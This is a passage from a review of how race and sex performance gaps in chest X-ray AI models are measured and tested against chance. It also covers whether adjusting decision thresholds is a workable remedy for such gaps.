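In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) kept one of the same encoders, RAD-DINO, and changed the part that converts its output into scores. A more complex version of that part raised the ROC-AUC for pneumonia in MIMIC from 0.791 to 0.855, but differences between groups grew for some findings and shrank for others. They did not test whether these differences exceed what chance would produce. Some of the inconsistency may be noise,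 since chance alone gave a ROC gap of about 0.046 between four racial groups in MIMIC.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found larger differences in ranking in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. They tested an existing encoder trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They added classifiers to the unchanged encoder, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, and resampled the CheXpert test images to match the groups on age and disease rates. For pleural effusion, TPR minus FPR was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average over groups. ROC areas also differed more between groups than for an ordinary network. The study reports significance tests for differences in the encoder's output but not for the ROC gaps. Its results are still a reason to check each new model instead of assuming that race affects only the threshold.

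### Counting images instead of patients

MIMIC has about four test images per patient, and images of the same person tend to have similar scores. Four images of one patient therefore provide less information than four images of different patients. Many studies treat every image as independent, so they underestimate the gap expected by chance.

To measure the effect, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients 100 times, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A valid test should then give a p value below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

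| Measure | Resampling patients | Counting images |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| FPR | 5.2% | 52.0% |

Counting images gave a false alarm in more than half of the FPR tests. Image counts can produce unequal FPRs with similar ROC areas even when the race labels are random, so they could have contributed to earlier reports of this contrast. Sutariya and Petersen found the same contrast in their "no finding" results, but they avoided the problem by keeping one image per patient. They also compared each group with all other patients, rather than the highest group with the lowest, so their test shows which group does worse.

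### Testing published results against chance

Lotfinia and colleagues then examined 22 published studies. Nine gave enough information to calculate how large a difference chance would produce in groups of the same size. Of 34 ROC gaps in these studies, one was significant under a standard formula for the variance of ROC-AUC, and none under a more cautious one. Of 49 differences in sensitivity or FPR, 36 were significant. For chest X-rays, 16 of 21 were still significant after adjustment for repeated images.

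The two totals are not directly comparable because they come mostly from different studies. Twenty of the 34 ROC gaps come from a single study of pancreatic cancer scans, which tested the same patients under ten privacy settings. In the only two studies that report both kinds of measure, none of the 10 ROC gaps was significant, while 14 of the 20 differences in sensitivity or FPR were (11 after the adjustment). The contrast remains, but there is much less evidence for it than the totals suggest.

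Significance also depends heavily on group size. The one significant ROC gap, from MEDFAIR, was 0.014 between men and women in MIMIC, with at least 17,743 images of each sex. A ROC gap of 0.15 between light and dark skin in a skin cancer model was not significant, because only 48 images in one group showed cancer. When Lotfinia and colleagues simulated studies with a true ROC gap of 0.10, the cautious formula detected it in a median of 37% of studies and the standard one in 71%.

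Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a gap of similar size in *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*. Their model uses X-rays to distinguish two types of heart failure that need different treatment. Its ROC-AUC was 0.736 for Black patients (95% interval 0.598 to 0.870) and 0.612 for White patients (0.538 to 0.683). The test set had only 50 images from Black patients and 243 from White patients. The widths of the two ROC-AUC intervals imply that the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −0.03 to 0.28. Even with no true difference, groups of these sizes would show an average gap of about 0.06, half the observed gap.

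This uncertainty makes it hard to judge whether a change has helped. Varying the training images slightly gave areas of 0.777 for Black patients and 0.647 for White patients. Then adding patients' other illnesses, age, sex and race reduced the gap from 0.130 to 0.024, partly because the area for Black patients fell to 0.712. All three areas reported for Black patients lie well within the interval around the first.

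In *Unbiasing Fairness Evaluation of Radiology AI Model*, Liang, Chao and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the minority group with random samples of the same size from the majority group. They tested a model that detects heart disease in lung scans, using 12,641 scans of White patients and 371 of Black patients. Accuracy was 85.1% for White patients and 82.5% for Black patients, a significant difference in an ordinary test. But accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points across random samples of 371 White patients' scans, and the corrected p value was 0.076.

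Liang and colleagues' version for ROC curves is less convincing. The ROC-AUC was 0.868 for White patients and 0.846 for Black patients. They compared the Black patients' curve with the curve of each White sample. White patients did significantly better in 2,360 comparisons and Black patients in 22, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the model is unfair. But every comparison uses the same 371 scans of Black patients, so repeating it will not reveal whether their ROC-AUC is low by chance. By the standard formula, the ROC-AUC for Black patients has a standard error of roughly 0.025, larger than the 0.022 gap between the groups.

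### Separate thresholds as a remedy

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers and hospitals who find a race difference should examine each group's threshold before retraining the model, but they did not test this remedy. Changing a threshold takes little work, but it only reduces one kind of error by increasing another.

For MIMIC patients under 40, a lower threshold could raise sensitivity for Hispanic or Latino patients from 50% to 70%, the level for White patients. Assuming normal distributions, their FPR would rise from 13% to about 27%. Among 1,000 such patients, 100 of whom have the finding, the lower threshold would find 20 more cases and cause about 130 more false alarms.

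Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, 2026) measured this trade-off for rare chest X-ray findings. Without retraining the model, they chose a new threshold for each finding to detect as many cases as possible in the worst-served group while keeping at least 5% of positive results correct. In VinDr-CXR, the share of cases missed in the worse-served sex fell from 51% to 16%. Average precision did not change, but the model flagged 38.9 rare findings per 100 X-rays, up from 4.9. In MIMIC, the share missed in the worst-served racial group fell only from 95% to 88%, while flags rose from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 X-rays.

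Each of these thresholds applies to everyone, so a hospital can use it without knowing a patient's group. Developers still need group information to choose the threshold, and that information is often missing. Only 49% of the VinDr-CXR test images had usable information on sex, and only 31% had an age. Each rare finding also had only 3 to 19 positive images, which Pham and colleagues consider too few for precise estimates. Setting a separate threshold for each group requires enough positives in every group. If a developer uses 20 positives to set a threshold for 80% sensitivity, the true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

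Using a separate threshold for each group also requires the hospital to know each patient's group and act on it. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of addiction treatment, describes a common tool that sets these thresholds automatically. When fixed thresholds cannot meet the fairness requirement exactly, the tool may choose between thresholds at random. Two patients in the same group with the same score can then get different results, which a hospital might find hard to justify to patients.

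The sources disagree about whether to use race at all. Shu and colleagues warn that using race as an input may be unacceptable in some settings, although leaving it out of their model lowered overall ROC-AUC from 0.758 to 0.694. Glocker and colleagues note ethical and regulatory limits but also cite research in which fair results sometimes require information about group membership. Kallus and Zhou noted that, for risk scores, anti-discrimination law can require the same threshold for all groups.

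Some alternatives do not use race. In a 2024 study that Lotfinia and colleagues re-examined, Lotter set a separate threshold for each X-ray view. In one model, the race difference in sensitivity fell from 7.7 to 4.2 percentage points, but the difference in FPR fell only from 9.2 to 7.9. Race differences in FPR were also much larger in the combined data than within either hospital, so setting a separate threshold for each hospital could remove the part that comes from differences between hospitals.

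Whether the remaining difference needs correcting depends on its cause, which Lotfinia and colleagues did not identify. If one group's scores are too low for its actual risk, a lower threshold for that group corrects a mistake. If the scores are calibrated and the groups have different mixes of risk, a lower threshold for one group means the hospital follows up its patients at a level of risk at which it sends others home. A hospital cannot use ROC areas to tell these cases apart, so it should check calibration in each group before changing its thresholds.
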